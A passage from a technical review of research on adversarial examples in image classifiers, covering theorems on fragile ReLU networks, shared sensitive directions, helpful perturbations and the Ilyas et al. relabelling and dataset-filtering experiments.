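$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i^\top x,\, 0),$$

and its label is the sign of $N(x)$. Training changes the weights $w_i$, while each $u_i$ stays at $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. All training images lie exactly in a subspace, with $\ell$ dimensions left over. Every gradient update to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training images, so it lies in the subspace too. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value, however long training lasts.

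At an image that activates $k$ of the hidden units, the slope of the score perpendicular to the subspace is then very likely to be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2md}}.$$

If half of the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are left over, this is about 0.47. The theorem is consistent with the attacks of Shamir and colleagues on linearly mapped data, which stayed within the subspace, because it gives only a minimum for the perpendicular slope, and training may make the slope within the subspace far steeper.

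A large slope doesn't guarantee that a short step will change the label, so Melamed and colleagues prove a second theorem. It shows that steps along a single perpendicular direction, with the sign chosen for each image, can change the label of every image in the subspace. The length needed is proportional to the network's score on the image. When the shares of active units and left-over dimensions are fixed, this length doesn't grow with $d$ for a given score, whereas the typical length of an image grows as $\sqrt{d}$. But the proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which no network with more than eight hidden units can satisfy in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of the proof.

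If leftover random weights cause the problem, shrinking them should help. Smaller initial weights reduce the perpendicular slope in proportion, and L2 regularisation shrinks the perpendicular part of the weights at every training step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on three-layer networks, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Smaller weights increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the subspace, but barely changed it for attacks within the subspace.

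Real images fit the assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, the 2,974 directions outside the leading 98 hold 10% of the variance, so training changes the weights along them too. This may be one reason weight decay has helped ordinary networks only modestly.

### Training that settles on fragile networks

Training can also produce fragile networks through the weights it does change. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their proof builds on a known result about such training. Once a network labels every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

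$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class. In words, training favours small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. For a ReLU network, small weights can bring it closer.

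Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with $d$ training examples that are all perpendicular to one another and have length $\sqrt{d}$, half of them in each class. One network labels them by giving each example its own hidden unit, with a threshold so high that the other examples are far from activating it. In 3,072 dimensions, changing a label then takes a perturbation of length about 28. A second network gives the same scores with weights half as large and no thresholds, so the minimisation favours it. But in this network every example sits exactly at the point where all the other units switch on, so a perturbation of length 2.8 is enough to activate all the units of the opposite class slightly and make them together outweigh the correct one.

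The theorem shows that something similar happens at every stationary point of the minimisation problem, for any number of hidden units, as long as the training examples are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. A robust network exists for the same examples, so neither the data nor a lack of capacity makes fragility unavoidable. The theorems about distance in high-dimensional spaces, by contrast, apply to every classifier. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for one class, changes the predicted class of every training example on every network that training could reach, so it is universal and transferable.

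The theorem applies only to small training sets. In 3,072 dimensions, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, it allows about 1,000 exactly perpendicular examples but only about eight random ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and they are far from perpendicular. The theorem also covers only attacks on the training examples. In experiments with random points and random labels in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, the predicted perturbation still worked with many more examples than the theorem allows. It changed the classification of every example in the group with the lowest scores for their correct class, and this group made up at least 92% of the training set.

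Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, remove two of these restrictions. Their data form clusters, each with a single label, and the training set can be arbitrarily large. They prove that gradient flow leads to networks that classify new examples accurately, even when the networks have far more parameters than training examples. However, a perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ can change the label these networks give a new example, although a network exists that would require a perturbation of about $\sqrt{d}$. The same preference for small weights therefore produces both the accuracy on new data and the fragility.

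The clusters must be few, tight and nearly perpendicular. For ten perpendicular clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with centre coordinates of typical size 1, the conditions of Frei and colleagues hold only if the noise within each cluster has a standard deviation below about 0.017. Photographs of dogs vary far more than that. Both theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer.

The direction of the perturbation in Vardi and colleagues' theorem also differs from what the off-manifold account would suggest. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the training examples in one class minus the sum of those in the other, so it stays within the space that the training examples span. If the classes are equally large, it is parallel to the line joining the class means, the direction along which Tanay and Griffin's most robust linear classifier separates the classes.

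## Experiments showing that attacks and correct classification use the same directions

In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, the perturbation follows a direction that also separates the classes well. If attacks on ordinary image networks work the same way, making a network less sensitive to attacks should also make it less accurate. Jetley and colleagues argue that this happens, and a simple model shows how it could.

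### A model with many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a classification problem in which the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and almost every input feature is only weakly correlated with the label. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. Suppose there are 3,072 of them, as many as the values in a CIFAR-10 image, and $\eta$ is 0.05. A single feature has the same sign as the label only 52% of the time. Averaging all of them keeps the mean at $0.05y$ but reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018, so the average has the right sign 99.7% of the time.

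An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.1 against the label moves the mean from $0.05y$ to $-0.05y$. The accuracy of the average then falls from 99.7% to 0.3%, although each feature has changed by only a tenth of its standard deviation. Many small changes add up, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. They took the alignment of the weights for granted, but in this model the weights align because every feature carries a little real information about the label.

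For the weak features, averaging assigns each input to the nearer class mean, and Tanay and Griffin showed that no other linear classifier has a larger average distance to the boundary. The vulnerability to attack is therefore not caused by overfitting, and more data or better regularisation would not reduce it.

The full model adds one strong feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of at least $2\eta$ can reduce its robust accuracy to at most

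$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 96% accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% accuracy has at most 19%.

The attack makes the weak features of an example from one class, A, look like those of the other class, B, but leaves the strong feature alone. If the strong feature was right, the result looks exactly like a natural B example whose strong feature is wrong. Such examples make up 5% of class B, so a classifier with an overall error rate of 1% can mislabel at most a fifth of them. The classifier therefore labels at least four fifths of these attacked A examples as B.

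A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack if the attack's budget is below 1. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak features are somewhat more informative, adversarial training of a linear classifier finds this solution, while ordinary training finds one with over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the robust information in the input is incomplete. If $p$ were 1, the strong feature alone would give a perfect and robust classifier. People seem to be both accurate and robust on photographs, which suggests that photographs contain enough robust information for most purposes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, and that networks may rely on fragile features even where robust ones would be enough.

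They looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the better-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding more of the other pixels raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

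### Three meanings of "cooperative"

"Cooperative" is a description of this relationship between attacks and accuracy, not an established name, and it could refer to any of three claims.

One claim is that attacks move an image along the same directions that the network's class scores respond to when it labels natural images. Another is that what the attack adds to the image is real evidence for the wrong class, so a different classifier could learn something from it about natural images. The last is that changing several pixels together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing each one separately.

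Some of these claims can be true without the others. In the weak-features model, attacks use shared directions and predictive patterns, but there is no joint action because the score is a plain sum. An attack on Tanay and Griffin's overfitted classifier for half-black and half-white images follows the classifier's weight vector, so the directions are shared, but that vector points mostly along noise that happened to separate the training images rather than a predictive pattern. Jetley and colleagues' experiments mainly concern shared directions. Joint action is discussed later, with the explanations of transfer.

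### Class scores along curved directions

Jetley and colleagues started from the finding that decision boundaries near different images curve along the same few directions. They asked how these directions relate to the classes, and computed a separate set for each class $c$.

1. Take an image $x_n$ that the network assigns to some other class $\hat{c}_n$, and use DeepFool to move it to a nearby point $z_n$ on the boundary with class $c$.
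2. Compute the Hessian of the score difference $f_c - f_{\hat{c}_n}$ at $z_n$.
3. Average these Hessians over all such images,

$$\bar{H}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_{f_c - f_{\hat{c}_n}}(z_n),$$

and compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the result.

The eigenvectors are directions in input space, and each eigenvalue measures the average curvature along one of them. Because ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, Jetley and colleagues estimated the Hessian by comparing gradients at nearby points, which in effect smooths the boundary. They also did not project each Hessian onto the boundary's tangent plane, so the eigenvectors describe curvature averaged over the images and may not be the exact principal directions at any one point.

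If the boundary with class $c$ bends around an image along some direction, a long enough step either way along that direction should move the image into class $c$. Where the curvature is negative, a long enough step should move images of class $c$ out of that class. Steps along flat directions should not change the classification.

To test these predictions, they moved natural images along each direction and plotted the class scores against step length. The scores changed as predicted. For the class "frog" in a CIFAR-10 network, one positively curved direction is a pattern of diamond-shaped stripes. Adding a faint version of it to a picture of a deer changed the label to "frog", and so did subtracting it. Moving pictures of frogs along a negatively curved direction changed their labels to other classes. Along the flat directions, the scores hardly changed over a wide range of step lengths.

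The link with class $c$ is partly built into the method, because each Hessian comes from a boundary with that class. But the calculation uses only the boundary's immediate surroundings, so it did not guarantee that the frog score would keep rising over long steps.

The curves had two other notable properties. They were roughly symmetrical, and they had almost the same shape for every image, differing mainly in height. In other words, if $s$ is the component of an image along one of these directions and $x_\perp$ is the rest of the image, the score is approximately

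$$f_c(x) \approx G(s) + H(x_\perp),$$

where $G$ and $H$ are functions that depend on the direction. The contribution of the diamond pattern to the frog score therefore depends on how much of the pattern is present and hardly at all on what else the picture shows. This makes universal perturbations possible, and it also explains why they push most images towards a few dominant labels: each such direction favours a particular class.

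Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry comes from contrast. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky differ from the background in opposite ways, but both are birds, so a useful detector has to respond to both a pattern and its negative. MNIST networks may lack this symmetry because the strokes in the dataset always have the same contrast with the background.

### Accuracy and attacks within the same subspaces

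If a network labels natural images by their components along the curved directions, it should not need their other components. Jetley and colleagues tested this by projecting every image onto a subspace and measuring the network's accuracy on the projected images. They built the subspaces from each class's most positively curved directions, its most negatively curved directions, both sets together, or its flattest directions.

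In many cases the network needed only relatively few highly curved directions to reach most of its decisions, and it made little difference whether the curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions were far less useful. Training and test accuracy rose almost together along the most curved directions and diverged only when less important directions were included. Jetley and colleagues take this as evidence against Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting causes the vulnerability, because the most vulnerable directions are the ones that generalise best.

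They then projected DeepFool, fast gradient sign method and universal perturbations onto the same subspaces and measured how much of the perturbations' length remained. The subspaces that preserved more of the network's accuracy also preserved more of this length.

DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method agree with the curved directions even though they use only first derivatives and the curved directions come from second derivatives. A symmetrical score curve is flat at its centre and gets steeper on either side, and it steepens faster the more it curves at the centre. An image with a sizeable component along a highly curved direction will therefore usually lie on a steep part of the curve, where a gradient attack has the most effect.

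This suggested a simpler way to find the directions. Jetley and colleagues stacked the DeepFool perturbations of many images into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the perturbations each accounts for. Projecting images onto the leading singular vectors gave the same pattern of accuracy as before. This method takes less computation than computing Hessians, so they could extend the experiment to ImageNet networks, using perturbations reduced to 100 by 100 and 120 by 120 pixels.

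They then reran DeepFool, restricting it to a given subspace. The perturbations were short when the subspace captured enough of the image for a person to recognise the object, and long when it did not. Part of this pattern is automatic, because adding directions to a subspace can never lengthen the shortest perturbation within it or reduce the share of the image it captures. The order in which directions are added is more informative, because the leading directions helped both the classifier and the attack sooner than the trailing ones did.

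Jetley and colleagues conclude that a defence that discards the vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy, and that the network will remain vulnerable along whatever directions it still uses. They tested this with image compression. They shrank 2,000 ImageNet images, enlarged them again to the 227 by 227 pixels that AlexNet expects, and passed them to the network. The table gives the share of images whose label changed when they applied DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network, at their original length and at several multiples of it.

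| Width after shrinking | Accuracy without attack | Original length | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking protected well against the original perturbations with a small loss of accuracy, but those perturbations were extremely short. Most of the protection had disappeared by the time they were ten times as long, when they were still no more than about 2% of the length of the images. An attack designed for the network and the shrinking step together was as effective as the original attack on the original network. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, since removing detail from photographs would reduce accuracy under any explanation of adversarial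 examples.

### Whether the overlap is trivial

An attack has to change the class scores, so it has to use directions that affect them. Attacks and classification therefore share some directions by definition. For a linear classifier the overlap is complete, because the shortest perturbation runs along the weight vector $w$, and the score depends only on the input's component along $w$.

Linear classifiers also show that the projection test is easier to pass than it seems. Projecting an image $x$ onto $w$ leaves $w^\top x$ unchanged, so a linear classifier gives every image the same label before and after the projection. This holds even for Tanay and Griffin's overfitted classifier, whose weight vector is almost all noise, with only a small remainder that helps it classify. Removing the noise would make the classifier far more robust without reducing its accuracy, but the projection test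 can't distinguish the noise from the useful part because both are combined in the single direction $w$.

The same could happen in a deep network. Each of the directions Jetley and colleagues found could combine a component that predicts the class with one that only makes the network sensitive. Their experiments show that the subspaces in which attacks lie contain the information the network needs. Suppressing those directions would necessarily reduce accuracy only if every component of them were useful, which the experiments don't show.

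Some of the results, however, are not true by definition. Nothing guarantees that a small number of directions will work for most images, that a direction will have nearly the same effect on a deer as on a truck, or that the most sensitive directions will generalise to test images. A network that had memorised random labels would also have directions to which its scores respond, but no subspace would give it better-than-chance accuracy on new images.

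The next section covers a test of a separate question, whether the perturbations contain predictive patterns. The test is to train a new classifier on perturbed images and measure its accuracy on natural ones.

### Perturbations that help

A perturbation can also move an image towards its correct class. With the sign of each step reversed, the usual attack lowers the loss for the correct label instead of raising it.

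*Amicable Aid* (2021) reports that a hundred such steps raised ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.15% to 100% without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of the range from black to white. Two other ImageNet networks and three CIFAR-100 networks also reached 100%. With almost no limit on the changes, the steps could destroy the picture entirely and ResNet50 would still give 87.62% of the images their original class.

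Finding one perturbation that helps many images is harder than finding one that harms them, because a helpful perturbation must leave every image in its own correct region, while a harmful one can move each image into any wrong region. The score curves of Jetley and colleagues suggest another reason, since a pattern that counts as evidence for "frog" helps only frogs. Finding a helpful perturbation became easier when the network had trained on images with extra noise along low-variance directions. The noise was meant to make the decision boundary closer to perpendicular to the data manifold, which would undo the tilt that Tanay and Griffin describe.

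In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues put patterns on objects to help vision systems perceive them. They designed a patch for each ImageNet class by placing it on training images at random positions and angles and adjusting its pixels to lower an existing network's loss. A patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by 26.3%. On images degraded by fog, blur, noise and other corruptions, it raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although they had used no corrupted images to design it. They also designed surface textures for a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a truck, which a classifier then recognised more reliably in a simulator, including in snow and fog. In another simulation, a drone landed more reliably on a pad with a pattern designed for its vision system.

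These results show that a network's sensitivity can lead to correct classifications as well as errors. But they are weak evidence that the sensitive directions carry real information about the classes, because whoever computes the perturbation or chooses the patch already knows the right answer and passes it on to the network.

Tao, Feng and colleagues show in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* that small perturbations can make a network classify images correctly even when it has learned little or nothing useful. They call these helpful perturbations "hypocritical examples" because someone could use them to make a bad classifier pass a test. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, about 90% of which were wrong. It scored 9.8% on clean test images, no better than guessing among ten classes, and 100% when the images had helpful perturbations within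 the usual limit of 8/255. Helpful perturbations also raised the accuracy of a small, untrained fully connected network from 8.56% to 99.56%.

Helpful perturbations worked on both networks, although neither had learned anything about the classes. Their success therefore shows only that a network is sensitive enough for small changes to produce almost any label, not that it has learned the classes. The result for the untrained network also fits the theorems about random weights, in which a short perturbation can change an arbitrary label.

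It is more informative to compare pushing a misclassified image towards its true class with pushing it towards some other class. Tao and colleagues did this for adversarially trained networks, which are less sensitive overall. Perturbations towards the true class raised one network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.08% to 96.92%, correcting about four fifths of its mistakes. Perturbations towards a particular wrong class succeeded much less often, especially on datasets with 100 or 200 classes. The images these networks misclassified therefore tended to lie closer to their true class than to most others, as one would expect if the networks were using some of the right evidence.

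### Universal and image-specific perturbations

Much of the evidence that attacks and correct classification use the same directions comes from patterns that work on many images. On GoogLeNet, however, universal perturbations were about twenty times as long as the ones DeepFool finds for single images. A pattern that affects every image at the larger size may do little to help explain how the smaller perturbations work.

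Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found a difference between the two kinds of perturbation. They gave a network an image, a perturbation, and the sum of the two as separate inputs, and recorded the scores of all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each. They computed the correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for each part to see whether the image or the perturbation had more influence on the result.

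They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases that photograph had the higher correlation.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 label every image "sea lion". The network's scores for the perturbed image correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with its scores for the original image, so the image acted much like noise. A universal perturbation without a target label also dominated the image, though less strongly. They conclude that universal perturbations contain their own features, which the network detects regardless of the image.

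If the images act only as background noise, the choice of images used to compute the perturbation should not matter much. Zhang and colleagues computed universal perturbations from unrelated photo collections, including one of landscapes and rooms, and these worked almost as well on ImageNet as perturbations computed from ImageNet itself. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background does need to resemble natural images somewhat.

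Perturbations made for a single image behaved differently. The network's scores for such a perturbation alone correlated only weakly with its scores for the perturbed image. The scores for the original image correlated better, even though the perturbation had changed the predicted label. Zhang and colleagues infer that such a perturbation forms the features of the target class only in combination with its image.

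This seems to conflict with Jetley and colleagues, who found that DeepFool's image-specific perturbations lie in the same subspaces as universal ones. The symmetrical score curves could reconcile the two. If a direction contributes $s^2$ to a class score, where $s$ is the image's component along it, then adding 1 to a component of 10 raises the contribution from 100 to 121, and adding 1 to a component of −10 lowers it from 100 to 81. The same perturbation on its own contributes only 1. A small perturbation could therefore use a shared direction and still look like noise in isolation, because its effect depends on how much of the pattern the image already contains. A universal perturbation is large enough to contribute a lot by itself.

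The sea lion experiments also cast doubt on whether the perturbation contains patterns that classifiers generally associate with sea lions. If it did, it should work on other networks. A perturbation made for VGG-16 caused that network to classify 82.90% of images as sea lions. The rate was 13.69% on the closely related VGG-19 and only 0.01% on ResNet-152. The perturbation still changed 36.73% of ResNet-152's labels, mostly to classes other than sea lion. The pattern may therefore be largely specific to the VGG networks, although Zhang and colleagues could make out shapes resembling sea lions in the perturbations.

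### Seven directions in an MNIST network

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, also report that attacks concentrate in a small subspace, but they find that subspace from the network's weights without computing any attack.

Their method rewrites the ReLU. A ReLU layer turns a vector $z$ into $\tfrac{1}{2}(z + |z|)$, where $|z|$ has the same entries as $z$ without their minus signs. Since $|z|$ has the same length as $z$, it is a mirror image of $z$, and one can write

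$$|z| = (I - 2vv^\top)\,z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^\top)\,z,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 parallel to $z - |z|$. For a given input, each ReLU layer therefore does no more than remove the component of $z$ along one direction. Multiplying out the whole network gives a part that is the same for all inputs and a correction that depends on the input. Apart from constant terms, the correction responds to only one direction in input space per ReLU layer,

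$$W_1^\top W_2^\top \cdots W_\ell^\top v_\ell,$$

where $W_1, \dots, W_\ell$ are the weight matrices up to layer $\ell$ and $v_\ell$ is that layer's $v$.

Johnson and Rim's convolutional network for MNIST has seven such layers once its pooling steps are rewritten as ReLU layers. This gives seven directions for each image in the 784-dimensional input space. They attacked the network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, using perturbations of up to 10% of the image's L2 length. The attacks succeeded on 28.01% of the test digits. When they removed the components of these perturbations along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the components along seven random directions reduced it only to about 25.42%.

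Moving digits along each of the seven directions by up to three times the original budget, without searching for an attack, produced errors on 7.79% of digits, compared with 1.88% for random directions. The classifier is therefore unusually sensitive to these seven directions, but AutoAttack finds much more effective combinations of them.

About two thirds of the successful attacks depended on the seven directions, but Johnson and Rim recomputed those directions for every image. Directions chosen separately for each image have a large advantage over random ones. If the scores are nearly linear, removing a single direction, the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores, would take away most of an attack's effect on that difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that seven fixed directions would work for all images, as the shared directions of Jetley and colleagues do for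 many.

The experiment also did not test whether accuracy falls when the seven directions are removed from the clean digits. The network amplifies changes along these directions, whatever the label. The result supports the claim that much of an attack's effect lies in a small subspace, but it does not show whether the network also needs that subspace to recognise digits.

### The cost of suppressing sensitive directions

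If vulnerability and accuracy have the same source, more accurate networks should be easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports this pattern across 18 ImageNet networks and fits the curve

$$\text{L-infinity distance} = \big(4.3\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 8.5\big) \times 10^{-2}.$$

By this formula, the perturbation size is about 0.046 at 60% accuracy and about 0.016 at 80%. The proposed explanation is that a network has to be sensitive to small differences to tell similar classes apart. Greater sensitivity to the details that separate two dog breeds improves accuracy, but it may also reduce the perturbation needed to change the network's classification from one breed to the other. However, the 18 networks differ in design as well as accuracy, so the curve doesn't show that accuracy itself caused the vulnerability.

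Jetley and colleagues' argument is about suppressing directions that a trained network already relies on. They cite DeepCloak, a defence by Gao and colleagues that made networks more robust but less accurate by switching off the units that change most under attack. A network trained differently from the start could learn to use other features, and they think a real solution would need to use features in a more sophisticated way than current networks do.

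Johnson and Rim's results are a possible counterexample. They trained a second MNIST network with a penalty on its response along the sensitive directions. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, at the same 10% budget, was 88.47%, compared with 71.47% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean digits did not fall (99.53%, compared with 99.48%). But MNIST is a poor test of the trade-off. When a network already recognises more than 99% of the digits, weak features can add very little to its accuracy, so losing them barely lowers it.

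## Training new classifiers on adversarial examples

Even if attacks and correct classification use the same directions, perturbations may not contain patterns that predict the class. Training a new network on perturbed images tests this more directly. If the patterns in a perturbation matter only to the network it fools, the new network should learn nothing from them that helps it classify ordinary photographs.

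Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues ran this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). The new networks classified many ordinary test images correctly, even though they were trained only on pictures that looked mislabelled to people. The paper's title supplied the terms for the debate that followed. Adversarial examples are "bugs" if they exploit a sensitivity that is useless for classifying natural images, such as a response to noise in the training set, and "features" if they exploit patterns that predict the class.

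### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Let the two classes have labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, for instance a score for how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

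It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives an attacker who chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but doesn't meet the robust condition for any γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. The average of the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model is an example, because a small shift changes its correlation with the label from 0.94 to −0.94.

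In ordinary training, a network can lower its loss by using any feature that correlates with the label, robust or not, so it will tend to use non-robust features if the data contain them.

Ilyas and colleagues define useful, non-robust features very broadly. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that has the same values on all natural images but very different values right next to those images. This function is just as useful and not at all robust, but its fragility is not evidence about the data. In another comment, Goh constructed a feature by adding a useful, robust pattern to a useless, fragile one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such features, but argue that their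 experiments rule out these features as an explanation of the results.

### The relabelling experiment

The experiment on CIFAR-10 has five steps.

1. Train a network, here a ResNet-50, on the original images in the ordinary way. This is the source network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use projected gradient descent to lower the source network's loss for that class. The attack takes 100 steps within an L2 budget of 0.5, which is a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 grey levels.
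3. Give the perturbed image the target label. A dog perturbed towards "cat" now has the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images only, without adversarial training.
5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, each image gets a target drawn at random from all the classes. In the fixed version, each class gets the next class in the list as its target, so every bird is relabeled "cat". They repeated the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad kinds of animal. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images.

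| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the set are dogs. Unless the test images are balanced across the nine classes, a network that always predicted "dog" would score well above the one in nine expected from guessing.

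The new CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so their accuracy is not specific to the original test images.

### Why the choice of target matters

When target labels are chosen at random, an image's visible content is unrelated to its label. Dogs appear equally often under "cat", "ship" and every other label, so the new network can learn to predict the labels only from the perturbations. But the perturbations may not contain non-robust features, because they could contain faint traces of robust ones instead.

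*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because the attack can change it by only 0.1, which is too little to reverse its sign. Randomly relabelling the images reduces the feature's correlation with the label to zero. The attack then shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label, which raises the correlation to 0.1. A new network could learn this weak correlation and use it to classify clean images, where the correlation is 1.

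Goh called this effect robust feature leakage and devised a way to measure it. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he found that leakage alone could give a network a little test accuracy in the random version.

The fixed version controls for leakage. Every bird is labeled "cat", so the visible content predicts the assigned label perfectly during training but predicts the wrong label on the test set. In the example with a feature of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, swapping the two labels gives a correlation of −1, and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A network that learned the visible content would call clean birds "cat" and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have relied more on something in the perturbations than on the visible content.

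As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed perturbations on an adversarially trained source network, which responds much less to non-robust features. They also tested the networks trained in the fixed version on a test set whose labels they had shifted by the same rule.

| Source network | Random targets, correct test labels | Fixed targets, correct test labels | Fixed targets, shifted test labels |
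|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

In the fixed version, the new network mostly learned to call birds "cat", consistent with the pictures and labels, when the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network. It mostly ignored the visible content when they came from the ordinary network. The 25.2% score in the random version probably comes from leakage, since it disappears when the targets are fixed.

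The fixed version also answers Goh's objection about mixed features. Suppose a source network relies on the sum of a useful, robust pattern and a useless, fragile one. An attack would mostly change the useless part. A new network trained on the fixed version would then learn to associate the useless part with the assigned label and the robust part with the wrong class. It would do badly on clean images, because the useless part would give no information and the robust part would mislead.

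The random version is less decisive because a small leak of the robust part could let the new network reproduce the source network's classifications, even if the source network's fragility came entirely from noise.

### Filtering a dataset through a robust network

If networks are fragile because they learn non-robust features, ordinary training on images without those features should produce a robust network. Nobody has a list of these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. They assumed that this network relies mainly on robust features and rebuilt each training image from the network's representation of it.

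Let $g(x)$ be the activations in the network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes the class scores. For each training image $x$, they started from an unrelated training image and changed it by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \ \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The resulting image $x_r$ got the label of $x$. Features that the robust network uses should have nearly the same values in $x_r$ as in $x$. Other features should keep their values from the starting image, which has no systematic connection with the label. This assumes that adjusting the features in $g$ doesn't change the others, an assumption that Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly.

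They trained new networks on the filtered images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set. For comparison, they repeated the filtering with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
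| Ordinary, images filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images was therefore enough for ordinary training to produce a considerably robust network. Starting from random noise instead of another photograph also worked, giving 84.10% clean accuracy and 48.27% robust accuracy at the smaller budget. Neither projected gradient descent with up to 2,500 steps nor a separate attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss lowered the robust accuracy by more than 2%.

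Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no standard part of training, such as the ResNet architecture or stochastic gradient descent, fully explains adversarial examples, because the same methods produced a much more robust network from the filtered images.

The experiment doesn't show which features the filter removed. The robust network shaped every filtered image, so it may have passed on part of how it classifies images as well as removing fragile patterns. The new networks can't simply have copied its weights, because networks with different architectures gave the same results. Robustness also declined outside the training set. At the smaller budget, robust accuracy fell from 77.33% on the filtered training images to 62.49% on new filtered images and 48.27% on the original test images.

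### When the data and the norm measure distance differently

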